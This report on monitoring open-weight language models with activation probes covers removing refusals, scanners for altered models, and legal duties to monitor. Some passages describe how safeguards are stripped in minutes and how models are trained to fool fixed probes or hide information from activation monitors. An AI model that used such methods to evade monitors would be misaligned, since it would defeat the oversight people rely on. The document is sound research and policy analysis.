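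All of this assumes that whoever modifies the model wants the monitor to work. Duan tested only routine updates, with no attempt to fool the probes. Training that deliberately lowers a probe's score is a harder case. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that a fixed probe's score can then fall while the unwanted behaviour continues.

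## What happens when someone removes the safeguards on purpose?

Removing a model's refusals and escaping a monitor are separate acts. The developer trains refusal into the weights, so anyone who holds the weights can train or edit it out. A probe is separate from the weights, so a person running a private copy can leave it off. Removing safeguards therefore matters to internal-state monitoring mainly when someone else runs the altered model, such as a host serving a customer's version. The host can attach a probe, but this helps only if the altered model's activations still differ between harmful and harmless requests.

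### How common and effective is removal?

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found 8,608 repositories (download pages) on Hugging Face for models altered to remove their safeguards, with 43.1 million downloads by September 2025. In the published version, the altered models complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. Google's *Introducing AMS* (2026), which announced a tool for detecting altered models, draws on this study and cites more than 8,000 repositories, but gives the compliance rates as 74% and 19%.

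The count of altered models is probably too high. Sokhansanj searched for "roleplay" as well as "uncensored" and similar words, so the count may include models that nobody altered to remove refusals. One account held 18.5% of the repositories, and some of the busiest accounts seem to specialise in converting models to other file formats, so there are fewer distinct models than repositories. The compliance rates come from giving 50 requests to each of 20 altered models and five unmodified ones. Partial answers counted as compliance. Some requests concerned breaches of European or Chinese rules, so the rates don't show how often the models would help with a weapon.

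In *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI removed the safeguards from Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of many sizes and asked them about weapons. The original Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of questions about biological weapons, and the altered ones with up to 95%. Removing the safeguards hardly changed what the models knew. On a multiple-choice test of related biology, the smallest Llama scored about 55% and the largest about 85%, with or without safeguards.

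Dombrowski and colleagues estimate a model's effective dangerous capability by multiplying its test accuracy by its compliance rate. If both altered models complied with 95% of requests, the smallest would score 0.55 × 0.95 = 0.52 and the largest 0.85 × 0.95 = 0.81. With safeguards intact and 4% compliance, both would score less than 0.04. So the larger the model, the more dangerous capability its safeguards suppress, and a developer that tests only the original won't see this. The estimate is rough, because random guessing scores 25% on a four-option test, and a model that picks the right option may still give poor practical instructions.

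*Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned its open-weight model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to estimate how much harm an altered version could add. The fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" capability level in both fields. It was at most marginally more capable in biology than other open-weight models. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss, but they don't apply to later models. Kimi K3 has since completed a simulated network attack, according to TechInformed, so a developer would have to repeat the test for each new release.

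Safeguard removal is now also a commercial service. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month*, reported that a startup began selling access to altered open-weight models, including a version of GLM-5.3, in September 2026, with prices starting at $20 a month. In a May 2026 test by the Financial Times and the safety group Alice, which Mills also describes, existing tools removed the safeguards from Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared older and newer releases from the same model families, including Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4, and found that removal had become harder in some cases but not in others.

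### Do altered models still represent requests as harmful?

The main evidence that they do began with Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They read activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token before the answer. Between the two, chat software adds a few marker tokens to show that it is the model's turn. Activations at the end of the request grouped by whether the request was harmful, while those just before the answer grouped by whether the model was going to refuse.

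Zhao and colleagues checked that the earlier signal concerned harm by giving models a harmless request and asking whether it could cause harm. The models normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to the activations changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". They also found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests had very little effect on its internal representation of harm.

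*LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* uses this signal to build a classifier called Latent Guard. The LessWrong post of the same name reports that on Qwen2, Latent Guard correctly classified 75% of prompts that used persuasion to get around refusal, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. That was one of its best results, but the researchers describe it overall as competitive with dedicated text classifiers and sometimes better.

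Later experiments support the finding but show that an old probe may need adjusting. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models on harmful examples until they almost never refused, then applied probes trained on the original models. Across 72 cases, the AUC was between 0.750 and 0.995, so most of the probes still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones fairly well. But in 49 of the 72, the old threshold gave at most 60% accuracy because the scores had shifted. Resetting the threshold with harmless prompts alone gave accuracies from 45% to 97%.

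Some of what these probes detect may be vocabulary. A classifier that only counted words reached an AUC of about 0.84 on the same prompts, though the probes beat it in 67 of the 72 cases. Probes that Lee and colleagues trained on three base models with no safety training reached an AUC of 0.907 to 0.944, not far below the 0.946 to 0.976 for the safety-trained versions. Models therefore seem to learn most of this distinction from their original training on text, which would explain why it survives when someone removes the refusals.

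*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) suggests why the old thresholds fail. The researchers made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models using harmless data. They were not trying to remove safeguards, but compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points in 84 versions and reached 91.7% in one. They applied probes from the original model to each version, at the same two points that Zhao and colleagues had used.

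| | End of the request | Just before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest AUC in any fine-tuned version | 0.9987 | 0.981 |
| Harmful requests missed at the old threshold, where refusal had weakened | At most 3% | 39% (median) |
| Harmful requests from new sources flagged, original models | 27–51% | 97–99% |
| Harmless requests that sound harmful flagged, original models | 1–6% | 47–83% |

The first two rows support using a probe that reads the end of the request. Cao and colleagues scaled the scores so that the original model's harmless requests averaged 0 and its harmful ones averaged 1. In versions with weakened refusal, the harmful requests that the model complied with had a median score of 0.95 at the end of the request but 0.39 just before the answer. Lee and colleagues and Duan had both read the later point, where the signal follows refusal more than harm.

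The last two rows show that the probes did worse on harmful requests from sources not in their training data. The end-of-request probe caught about half of these requests at best, even on the original models. The probe just before the answer caught nearly all of them but also flagged many harmless requests. When the new harmful requests were mixed with ordinary ones, the end-of-request probe's AUC was 0.83 to 0.96 on the original models and fell by at most 0.07 after fine-tuning. The near-perfect figures in the first row are therefore a poor guide to how well the probes would work on live traffic.

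Editing refusal out of the weights also seems to leave information about moral content in place. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) tested this on an OLMo, a Qwen and a Llama model. Refusals of harmful requests fell to zero in the first two and by about half in the Llama. New probes for moral content were still 100% accurate on all three. This shows that the information survived, but it doesn't show whether a probe made before the edit could still read it.

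Someone who has altered a model can also train it further to evade a monitor. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* took a version of Llama 3 8B that no longer refused and trained it against a fixed probe until the probe stopped flagging harmful answers. A newly trained probe could still tell harmful answers from harmless ones. *Neural Chameleons* (2025), cited in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), reports that models can also learn to hide information from activation monitors they have never encountered.

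A host that runs an altered model can therefore probably still detect many harmful requests. It would have to either read the end of the request or train a new probe on the altered version. It would also have to set the threshold on its own traffic.

However, most altered models probably don't run on a commercial host. In October 2025 Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models. More than half of the altered models in the study came in a file format designed for home computers. The startup that Mills describes does run altered models on its own servers, and it offers customers audit logs and rules for escalating problems. It could add a probe, but it has little commercial reason to block requests, because its customers pay for models that don't refuse them.

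Many other machines fall between a home computer and a commercial host. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,000 publicly reachable machines running open models without the guardrails and monitoring that platforms provide by default. Nearly half could use tools, for example to run code. Most of the machines run the same handful of models, so a few probes could cover a large share of them, but each operator would have to install a probe.

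### Checking a downloaded model with Google's scanner

A company that downloads a model from a stranger's page may not know that someone has removed its safeguards. Google released the Activation-based Model Scanner (AMS) in April 2026 to check for this. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, explains how it works. The scanner feeds the model 16 pairs of prompts for each of three concepts, one of which is harmful content. In one pair, the first prompt asks how to build an explosive device at home and the second asks how to build a birdhouse. AMS finds a direction by difference in means and scores every prompt along it. Then:

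separation = (mean score of harmful prompts − mean score of harmless prompts) ÷ pooled standard deviation

Suppose the harmful prompts average 10 and the harmless ones 2, with a standard deviation of 2 in each group. The separation is 4. AMS passes a model with a separation above 3.5, gives a warning between 2 and 3.5, and rates anything lower as critical. If an alteration pulled the harmful average down to 5, the separation would be 1.5, and AMS would rate the model critical.

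A second, optional check compares the model with a trusted copy of the original. The two models' directions must have a cosine similarity above 0.8 (1 means they are identical), and the separation must have changed by less than 20%. A scan takes 10 to 40 seconds. Google says the tool works "without sending a single prompt", which is misleading, because the scan runs prompts through the model. It saves time by not generating answers.

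Messenger tested AMS on 14 models and separately gave each model 20 harmful requests. The table shows seven of them.

| Model | Separation for harmful content | First check | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, original | 4.66 | Pass | 5% |
| Gemma 2 9B, refusal edited out | 4.54 | Pass | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 5.67 | Pass | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, refusal edited out | 3.33 | Warning | 93% |
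| Llama 3.1 8B, uncensored fine-tune | 5.45 | Pass | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base model | 0.69 | Critical | 75% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3, original | 1.39 | Critical | 95% |

Messenger also classified each of the 14 models using thresholds set on the other 13. The scanner's rating matched the model's category in 10 cases (71%). Two of the four mismatches shouldn't count as errors. Mistral 7B is labeled an ordinary chat model, but it complied with nearly every harmful request, so a critical rating was fair. The scanner gave the Llama with its refusals edited out a critical rating instead of a warning, which also seems fair.

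The other two mismatches are altered models that passed, and Google's announcement mentions neither. Messenger says the second check catches the altered Gemma, but the check would have to read several layers to do so reliably. At the layer where AMS would normally read that model, the similarity was 0.83 and the separation had changed by about 15%, both within the stated limits. The similarity fell to 0.70 at some other layers.

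The uncensored fine-tune of Llama passed both checks, and Messenger found no layer that revealed the alteration. This fits what Zhao, Lee and Cao found. Someone had trained the model to comply, but its activations still separated harmful from harmless requests. This separation would help a host's probe work on the altered model, but it also prevents AMS from detecting the alteration.

Messenger attributes the low scores of base models to their never having learned to represent harmful and harmless content separately. That is hard to reconcile with Lee and colleagues' results, which include an AUC of more than 0.9 from base models. If the scores followed a bell curve, a separation of 0.69 would give an AUC of only about 0.69. The prompts may account for some of the difference, because the two prompts in an AMS pair share much of their wording, which makes them harder to tell apart by vocabulary.

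The measurements are also imprecise because they use only 16 pairs per concept. In 26 of 42 cases, the 95% confidence interval included the pass mark of 3.5. Messenger recommends using the lower end of the interval, but four of the six ordinary chat models that passed would then fall below 3.5.

Cao and colleagues' results suggest another way to check a model: applying the original model's probe just before the answer. Among fine-tuned versions of the same model, those that had lost more of their refusals generally showed a smaller gap between harmful and harmless requests at that point. However, the size of the gap meant different things in different models, and they did not test models that someone had altered on purpose.

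Google expects companies to run AMS before they deploy a model, and sites that share models to run it when people upload or download them. A company may want to avoid altered models, and a site may want to label them. Messenger advises against relying on AMS alone and recommends testing how a model responds to harmful requests even if the model passes. Someone who wants an uncensored model has no reason to run AMS, except perhaps to find out whether an altered model would pass.

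A scan before use reads the model's activations on a fixed set of test prompts, so it checks the weights only as they are on the day of the scan. It isn't monitoring, because it doesn't show what users later ask or how the model responds. An unaltered model that passes can still help an attacker who finds a prompt that gets around its refusals. To detect this, a company has to run a probe or another monitor while people use the model.

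### Can developers make safeguards harder to remove?

Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. A developer can therefore only hope to make removal slow and expensive. One approach is to protect the layers where refusal seems to arise. Lee and colleagues found that this helped when a few harmful examples got into the training data by accident, but not when someone was determined to remove the refusals.

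Filtering the original training data is more promising because it affects what the model knows. If a model never learned how to make a pathogen more dangerous, removing its refusals won't reveal the method. Casper and colleagues report that filtering out material on an entire field of science or engineering can produce more durable safeguards. One such filter for biological risks used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, though it also discarded many harmless documents.

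Filtering does much less to make refusal itself durable, and it has not worked well for narrow scientific topics. One attempt on gpt-oss was ineffective even for biology, so the details of the filter seem to matter. It is also unclear whether filtering can limit a model's ability to hack, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge about computer systems.

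## Is anyone obliged to monitor?

The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do not mention a model's activations or require anyone to read them. The same appears to be true of the main US federal measures and China's national safety framework. Some of these rules require companies to track what happens after release, but mostly through incident reports and logs.

### Developers in the European Union

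The AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose what it calls systemic risk. It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can designate smaller models too. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, these developers must test their models, including with simulated attacks, and must assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that stem from the models' use. They must also protect the models against theft, track serious incidents, and report those incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

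The incident duty requires a developer to learn about harm after release, but not to watch anyone use the model. A developer could probably meet that duty with a reporting form and staff who follow up on the reports.

Publishing the weights doesn't remove these duties, because the Act's open-source exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. For other models, the exemption frees a developer from keeping technical documents for the authorities, supplying documents to companies that build on the model and, if the developer is outside the EU, appointing a representative there. It requires a free licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model, so a developer that forbids certain uses may not qualify. Below the systemic-risk level, a developer has no duty under these rules to track incidents, whether its model is open or closed.

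A developer can show that it complies by following the Commission's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined to in July 2025, but a company that doesn't sign has to find another way to show that it complies. The Code's safety chapter commits signatories to monitoring after release. A signatory has to monitor its model in any of its own products that use it. For use elsewhere, the Code suggests methods such as collecting user feedback, opening reporting channels and searching public forums and code repositories for signs of how people use the model.

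The Code's suggestions include monitoring aspects of a model that outsiders can't see, such as the hidden chain of thought of models whose weights are not public. This is the suggestion closest to monitoring internal states, although a chain of thought is still text. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says the Code steers open-weight developers towards pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users, because monitoring these models after release is so difficult.

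Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. For an open-weight model, a withdrawal order could only end downloads from the developer's page. Developers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This extension covers Meta's Llama 3.3 but not OpenAI's gpt-oss, which was released on 5 August 2025.

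A newer rule comes closer to requiring monitoring. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people who haven't consented. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers systems intended for this purpose and systems that foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. The preamble lists refusal training, content filters and abuse detection as examples of safeguards. It adds that a company that keeps control of its system, for instance by offering it through a website, could track and report misuse.

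The preamble also takes into account how a company distributes its system, and gives open-source release as an example. A developer that publishes weights therefore seems to be required to include safeguards at release, but not to do much monitoring afterwards. The safeguards must withstand foreseeable attempts to bypass them "without significant technical modification". Fine-tuning a model to remove its refusals might count as a significant modification, even though it takes little effort.

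### Developers in the United States and China

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering them. Open-weight developers are not exempt, because the law counts publishing weights as deploying a model.

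Under SB 53, one type of incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This implies that developers monitor their models, but the law does not expressly require them to monitor how other people use those models. The 15-day reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, which gives developers little reason to look for incidents.

New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended to resemble SB 53, imposes no obligations until it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will then require large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

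The main federal measures are voluntary. A June 2026 executive order called for a framework under which developers give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The Commerce Department nonetheless used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw two models, which returned on 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, October 2026). The government could force the withdrawal because Anthropic ran the models itself.

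The other measure is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, a set of voluntary commitments that the law firm Arnold & Porter describes in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The six include Meta, Google and OpenAI, which have all published the weights of some models. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These standards may cover monitoring, but probably only on the companies' own machines.

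In China, the cybersecurity standards committee TC260 published its non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 on 14 September 2026. Tse and colleagues report that it encourages model developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, tell users about risks and security responsibilities, and specify prohibited uses. (Their text calls the framework version 2.0 in one place but cites version 3.0.) China's binding rules apply to companies that offer AI services to the public. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a company that discovers a user breaking the law must act against that user, keep records and inform the authorities, but a developer that only publishes a file has no users to act against.

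| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Does it require monitoring of use after release? | Does it mention internal states? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, developers of models with systemic risk | In force, with fines since August | Only tracking of serious incidents | No |
| EU AI Act, deployers of high-risk systems | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes | No |
| EU ban on abusive sexual images | In force since 2 December | Not expressly, but abuse detection is a suggested safeguard | No |
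| California's SB 53 | In force | No, only reporting of incidents | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts on 1 January 2027 | No, only reporting of incidents | No |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary | No, it concerns access before release | Not in Lawfare's account |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Not in the commitments Reuters describes | Not in the commitments Reuters describes |
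| China's Framework 3.0 | Guidance | Not in Tse and colleagues' account | Not in Tse and colleagues' account |

### When does a modifier become a developer?

Someone who fine-tunes a model can take on a developer's duties under the AI Act, but this rarely happens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set the test. According to a summary on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies a model may become the provider of a new one by significantly changing the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission will generally presume such a change if the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

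That is a large amount of fine-tuning. Alibaba trained its Qwen2.5 models on 18 trillion tokens, then trained Qwen2.5-Coder on a further 5.5 trillion. For a model of the same size, computing grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, so the extra training took about 31% of the original amount. An outside company doing the same training would have fallen just short of the threshold. Far lighter fine-tuning can make a probe inaccurate, so a company can modify a model enough to make a monitor unreliable without becoming obliged to replace it.

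The threshold is also a poor measure of danger. Removing a model's refusals takes very little compute but can make it comply with most dangerous requests. Under the case-by-case test, the Commission could perhaps treat this as a significant change in systemic risk. Its FAQ is more lenient, since it describes modifiers as becoming providers "specifically when" they exceed the one-third threshold. But the guidelines don't bind the courts, so a regulator could still argue that removing refusals is a significant change.

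Even a modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and the new training data. If the modified model poses systemic risk, the heavier duties apply as well. In California, a company that fine-tunes a small open model uses far fewer than the 10^26 operations specified in SB 53.

### Hosts

The AI Act imposes duties on providers, deployers, importers and distributors. A company that only rents out computers does not fall into any of these categories, though it can if it builds its own product on a model. Goodfire argues that whoever runs the computers should be responsible for monitoring, but the Act doesn't assign responsibility that way.

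Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, bars authorities from imposing a general duty on online intermediaries to monitor the information they store or transmit (Article 8). The law's preamble lists cloud computing as a hosting service, so a company that rents out machines probably has this protection. The protection is less certain for a host that also runs the model and generates the answers. It doesn't stop a host from choosing to monitor, and a host that learns of illegal content may have to remove it.

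American law similarly requires online service providers to report child sexual abuse material when they become aware of it, but expressly does not require them to search for it. A host that chose to run a probe to find such material would have to report what it found, which a cautious lawyer might see as a reason not to run one.

### Deployers and individuals

The AI Act's clearest duty to monitor use falls on deployers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether people can repay a loan. Article 26 requires a deployer to monitor the system's operation using the instructions that came with it. If the deployer sees a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

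The European Union's amending regulation postponed this duty from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's third annex, which include recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A company could therefore install a hiring system in November 2027 and run it for years without this duty.

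The company that supplies a high-risk system must also collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use. The law firm Steptoe writes in its summary, *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, that suppliers must still have a monitoring system and a plan, but the Commission no longer has to impose a standard template. It must instead publish guidance, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. That guidance would be an obvious place for the Commission to say when a supplier should read activations.

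Some deployers already have to monitor under other laws. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks to detect anomalous activity in their computer systems, which include any AI agents they run. In California, companies that offer companion chatbots must have a protocol for responding when users express suicidal thoughts, so they need a way to detect when this happens. US federal agencies must monitor their high-impact uses of AI under a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office. A probe or a text classifier could help with any of these duties, and deployers can choose which to use.

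Individuals have no obligations under the AI Act when they use a model for purely personal purposes. Criminal law still applies to what they do with it. Someone who uses a model at home to write fraudulent emails commits a crime by sending them, but running the model without a probe is not a crime.

### Obstacles to a duty

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked practitioners why so little monitoring happens. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) summarises three workshops with more than 250 participants and a review of 87 papers. Participants repeatedly asked who should monitor deployed systems and who should fix the problems found, and the report lists both as open questions. Some complained that nothing requires developers and deployers to care about harm to others. One called open-weight models "harder to monitor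 and impossible to retract".

The report comes from a body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes guidance, and is not binding. Its evidence is a collection of opinions, so it can't show how common each problem is. But several of the obstacles would make a legal duty to monitor hard to write. There are few agreed methods, so a regulator would struggle to define adequate monitoring. What to monitor also depends on the use, and technology changes so fast that a standard might be out of date within a year.

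Rao and colleagues list poor visibility into models as a gap. They cite a growing consensus that rigorous testing before release requires access to a model's internals, and argue that the same holds after release. Anyone who runs an open-weight model already has that access. The remaining gaps are mostly the others in their report, such as a lack of money, trained staff and customers willing to pay.

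Privacy is another obstacle. Logs can contain personal data that a company may not share without consent, and a host may have promised business customers not to look at their traffic. Stored activations probably raise the same problem, because they can reveal much about the text that produced them. Under the European Union's amended AI Act, data protection law continues to apply, so a deployer that saves activations needs a lawful reason to keep them and should decide when to delete them. A live probe that stores only a score is easier to justify than one that saves activations.

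### Licences and hosts' terms

Private agreements could fill the gap, since a developer can attach conditions to its weights. Many do, but the conditions usually cover how people may use the model, not whether they monitor it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a paper on truth probes, lists the licences of the models it used. Anyone who distributes a model derived from Llama 3.1 must follow Meta's rules on naming, attribution and acceptable use. Gemma 2 comes with Google's list of prohibited uses. Mistral 7B and most of the Qwen2.5 models in the paper use Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence without such a list.

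Developers that choose Apache 2.0 can't easily add restrictions. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that the licence grants such broad rights, and defines the conditions for redistribution so fully, that it leaves no room for limits on use. Alibaba, for example, has a usage policy for Qwen, but the model cards don't mention it.

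The Swiss developers of Apertus 1.5 released the weights under Apache 2.0 but put the download behind a page that records each person's agreement to an acceptable-use policy (*Apertus 1.5*, 2026). They do not claim that this is legally sufficient. Someone who gets the weights from a friend never sees the page and may be bound only by the Apache licence.

Restrictions also tend to disappear as people build on each other's models. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, examined 2.14 million model repositories on Hugging Face. They found 1,916 original models whose licences restricted harmful uses and traced 133,812 descendants over as many as ten steps of fine-tuning, merging or compression. For each descendant, they checked whether its public licence information still showed such a restriction. The share that did fell by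 half every 1.31 steps:

share after n steps = 0.5^(n/1.31)

This gives 59% after one step, 35% after two, 20% after three and about 2.5% after seven.

Xu and colleagues also asked whether an outsider could tell from public information which restrictions applied to a model. For models more than seven steps from the original, outsiders could not tell in at least 80% of cases. The paper calls this boundary the governance horizon. The first step matters more in practice, because most derivatives are close to the original. Only 38% of direct descendants had clear enough information. That share rose above half at some of the next three steps, then fell to 9% at the seventh.

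The study measures public evidence of restrictions, not their legal force. A restriction may still bind someone whose copy doesn't mention it, but a person who never saw it has no reason to follow it. A licence clause requiring monitoring would presumably disappear from copies in the same way.

Hugging Face could require better labelling. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, a rule that copied restrictions from parent to child models did not move the horizon unless the site enforced it for well over half of the unlabelled models. Many families had no labelled ancestor to copy from. Requiring every model to declare its terms worked better. At 75% enforcement, it moved the average horizon from seven steps to about 20, though individual runs varied widely. Part of that improvement comes from assuming that models with no known terms are restricted, which makes their status clear on paper but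 may not be what the original developer intended.

Hosts' terms typically forbid illegal use and let the host suspend an account, but they seldom require the host to look for violations. Participants in the NIST workshops said that many organisations don't check for violations at all, even though people can fine-tune models to produce child sexual abuse material. A customer that wants its host to monitor has to negotiate for it or buy it as a service.

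### Liability

Even without a duty to monitor, a company may have to pay for harm that monitoring would have prevented. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim compensation for injury, property damage and loss of data without proving that the manufacturer was careless. They must still show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect.

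Under the directive, a manufacturer can normally escape liability for a defect that arose after the product reached the market, but not if the defect was still within the manufacturer's control, for example because it failed to supply a necessary safety update. A developer that publishes weights gives up most of the control that a company keeps when it runs a model for its customers, so open release may reduce the developer's liability as well as its ability to monitor.

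The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for defects in the software. A developer that publishes weights to promote a paid service may well be acting commercially, and courts will have to decide which releases count as commercial. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) draws on the directive's logic to argue that commercial distributors of open-weight models should bear proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harm.

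In the United States, someone harmed by an AI agent could sue for negligence. Courts often ask whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it was likely to prevent. A probe adds almost nothing to the cost of running a model, so leaving it out is harder to defend, but the court would also have to count the staff time spent on false alarms. For now, few companies run probes on open-weight models, so a company without one could fairly say it followed normal practice. That defence will weaken if hosts start to include monitors as standard.

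### One agent and four companies

Suppose a software firm in Ireland downloads an open model with 30 billion weights, released in 2026 under Apache 2.0. The firm fine-tunes the model on customer-service records, rents machines from a host and sells the resulting agent to a bank. The agent answers customers and resets passwords. The firm fully controls the rented machines, so it can read the model's activations. The host supplies only hardware, and the bank sees only what the agent writes and does.

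As a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight per token. If the developer trained the model's 30 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, training took about 6 × (30 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or 2.7 × 10^24 operations. That is below 10^25, the threshold for presuming systemic risk under the law. The developer needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data, but it doesn't have to monitor the model.

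The firm's fine-tuning on 100 million tokens took about 1.8 × 10^19 operations. The threshold for becoming the provider of a new model is a third of the original training compute, or 9 × 10^23 operations, which is 50,000 times as much. The firm is therefore not the provider of a new model, but it is the provider of an AI system and must make sure customers know they are talking to a machine. An ordinary customer-service agent isn't high-risk, so neither the firm nor the bank has a duty to monitor it under the AI Act, now or later. The host has no duty to monitor it either.

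The resilience law still requires the bank to detect anomalies in its computer systems, and buying the agent doesn't transfer that duty to the firm. If an attacker tricks the agent into resetting hundreds of passwords, the bank needs a way to notice. It could simply count password resets. A probe might catch the attack sooner, but the bank would have to ask the firm for one.

Suppose the firm also sells a bank a version that decides who can have a loan, which makes it a high-risk system. From 2 December 2027, the firm will need a plan for monitoring the system in use, and the bank will have to monitor it according to the firm's instructions. The Act treats a bank as meeting its monitoring duty if it follows the internal governance rules in financial law. If the bank buys the system before that date, neither company will have these duties unless the design later changes significantly. It is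 unclear whether another round of fine-tuning would count as a significant change.

If the bank instead decided on its own to use the customer-service agent for loan decisions, it would take on the supplier's duties once the rules apply. The firm would normally have to help by providing information, but according to Steptoe it doesn't have to if it expressly ruled out changing the agent into a high-risk system. The bank could then be responsible for monitoring a model whose activations it cannot read.

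Liability falls mainly on the firm. A customer can claim against the firm as manufacturer if a defect causes the agent to delete the customer's personal files and the firm put the agent on the market after 9 December 2026. The firm can't avoid the claim by blaming the open model inside its product. A customer who loses only money has to rely on other law, probably starting with a claim against the bank.

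The firm can read the activations and has the most to lose from a defect, yet no public rule requires it to run a probe. Such a duty would most likely come from its contract with the bank. The bank could require a probe for harmful tool calls, a limit on false alarms per task, a new test after each round of fine-tuning and a named person who reviews the flags. For the loan system, the firm could also include the probe in its instructions for use. A deployer would then have a legal reason to check the flags, even though activations appear nowhere in the AI Act.

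## Which party is best placed to run the monitor?

The law mostly leaves companies to decide who monitors an open-weight model, and people in the field disagree about who should. Some want hosts to do it, and others want the sites that distribute models to do it. Some want developers to publish probes with their weights, or to delay releasing the weights. Others argue that openness itself improves oversight because more people can inspect the model. These proposals are compatible, but each would leave some copies of a model unmonitored.

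### Monitoring by hosts

Dan Balsam, the chief technology officer of Goodfire, argues that liability lies with whoever runs the computers, which makes the host the natural party to run the monitor. This oversimplifies current law, because the company that sells the finished product often carries more liability than the host. The argument also doesn't fit a company that only rents out machines, since its customer runs the model and controls the activations.

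The argument is stronger for a host that runs the model and sells access to its answers. That host can read the activations as the model computes them, knows which account sent the request and can block the answer. Like the provider of a closed model, it can also switch all its customers to a better probe at once.

Liability may also end up with hosts because nobody else can be found. *The Agents are Escaping*, an essay about the July attack on Hugging Face, points out that even OpenAI took ten days to acknowledge that the agents were its own, and asks who would compensate the victim if the agents hadn't come from a major model company. With an open-weight model, the developer may never learn that its model was involved, and the person who set up the agent may be untraceable. A host would at least have billing records, and a victim would have reason to sue it because it also has money.

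Goodfire would gain if hosts accepted this argument, because it sells them monitors. It also sells a research platform called Silico for $1,000 per seat per month, and research projects that can cost more than a million dollars, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. Anthropic has invested in the company, and OpenAI considered buying it, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. If a closed developer bought Goodfire, hosts of open models could end up relying on a competitor for their monitors.

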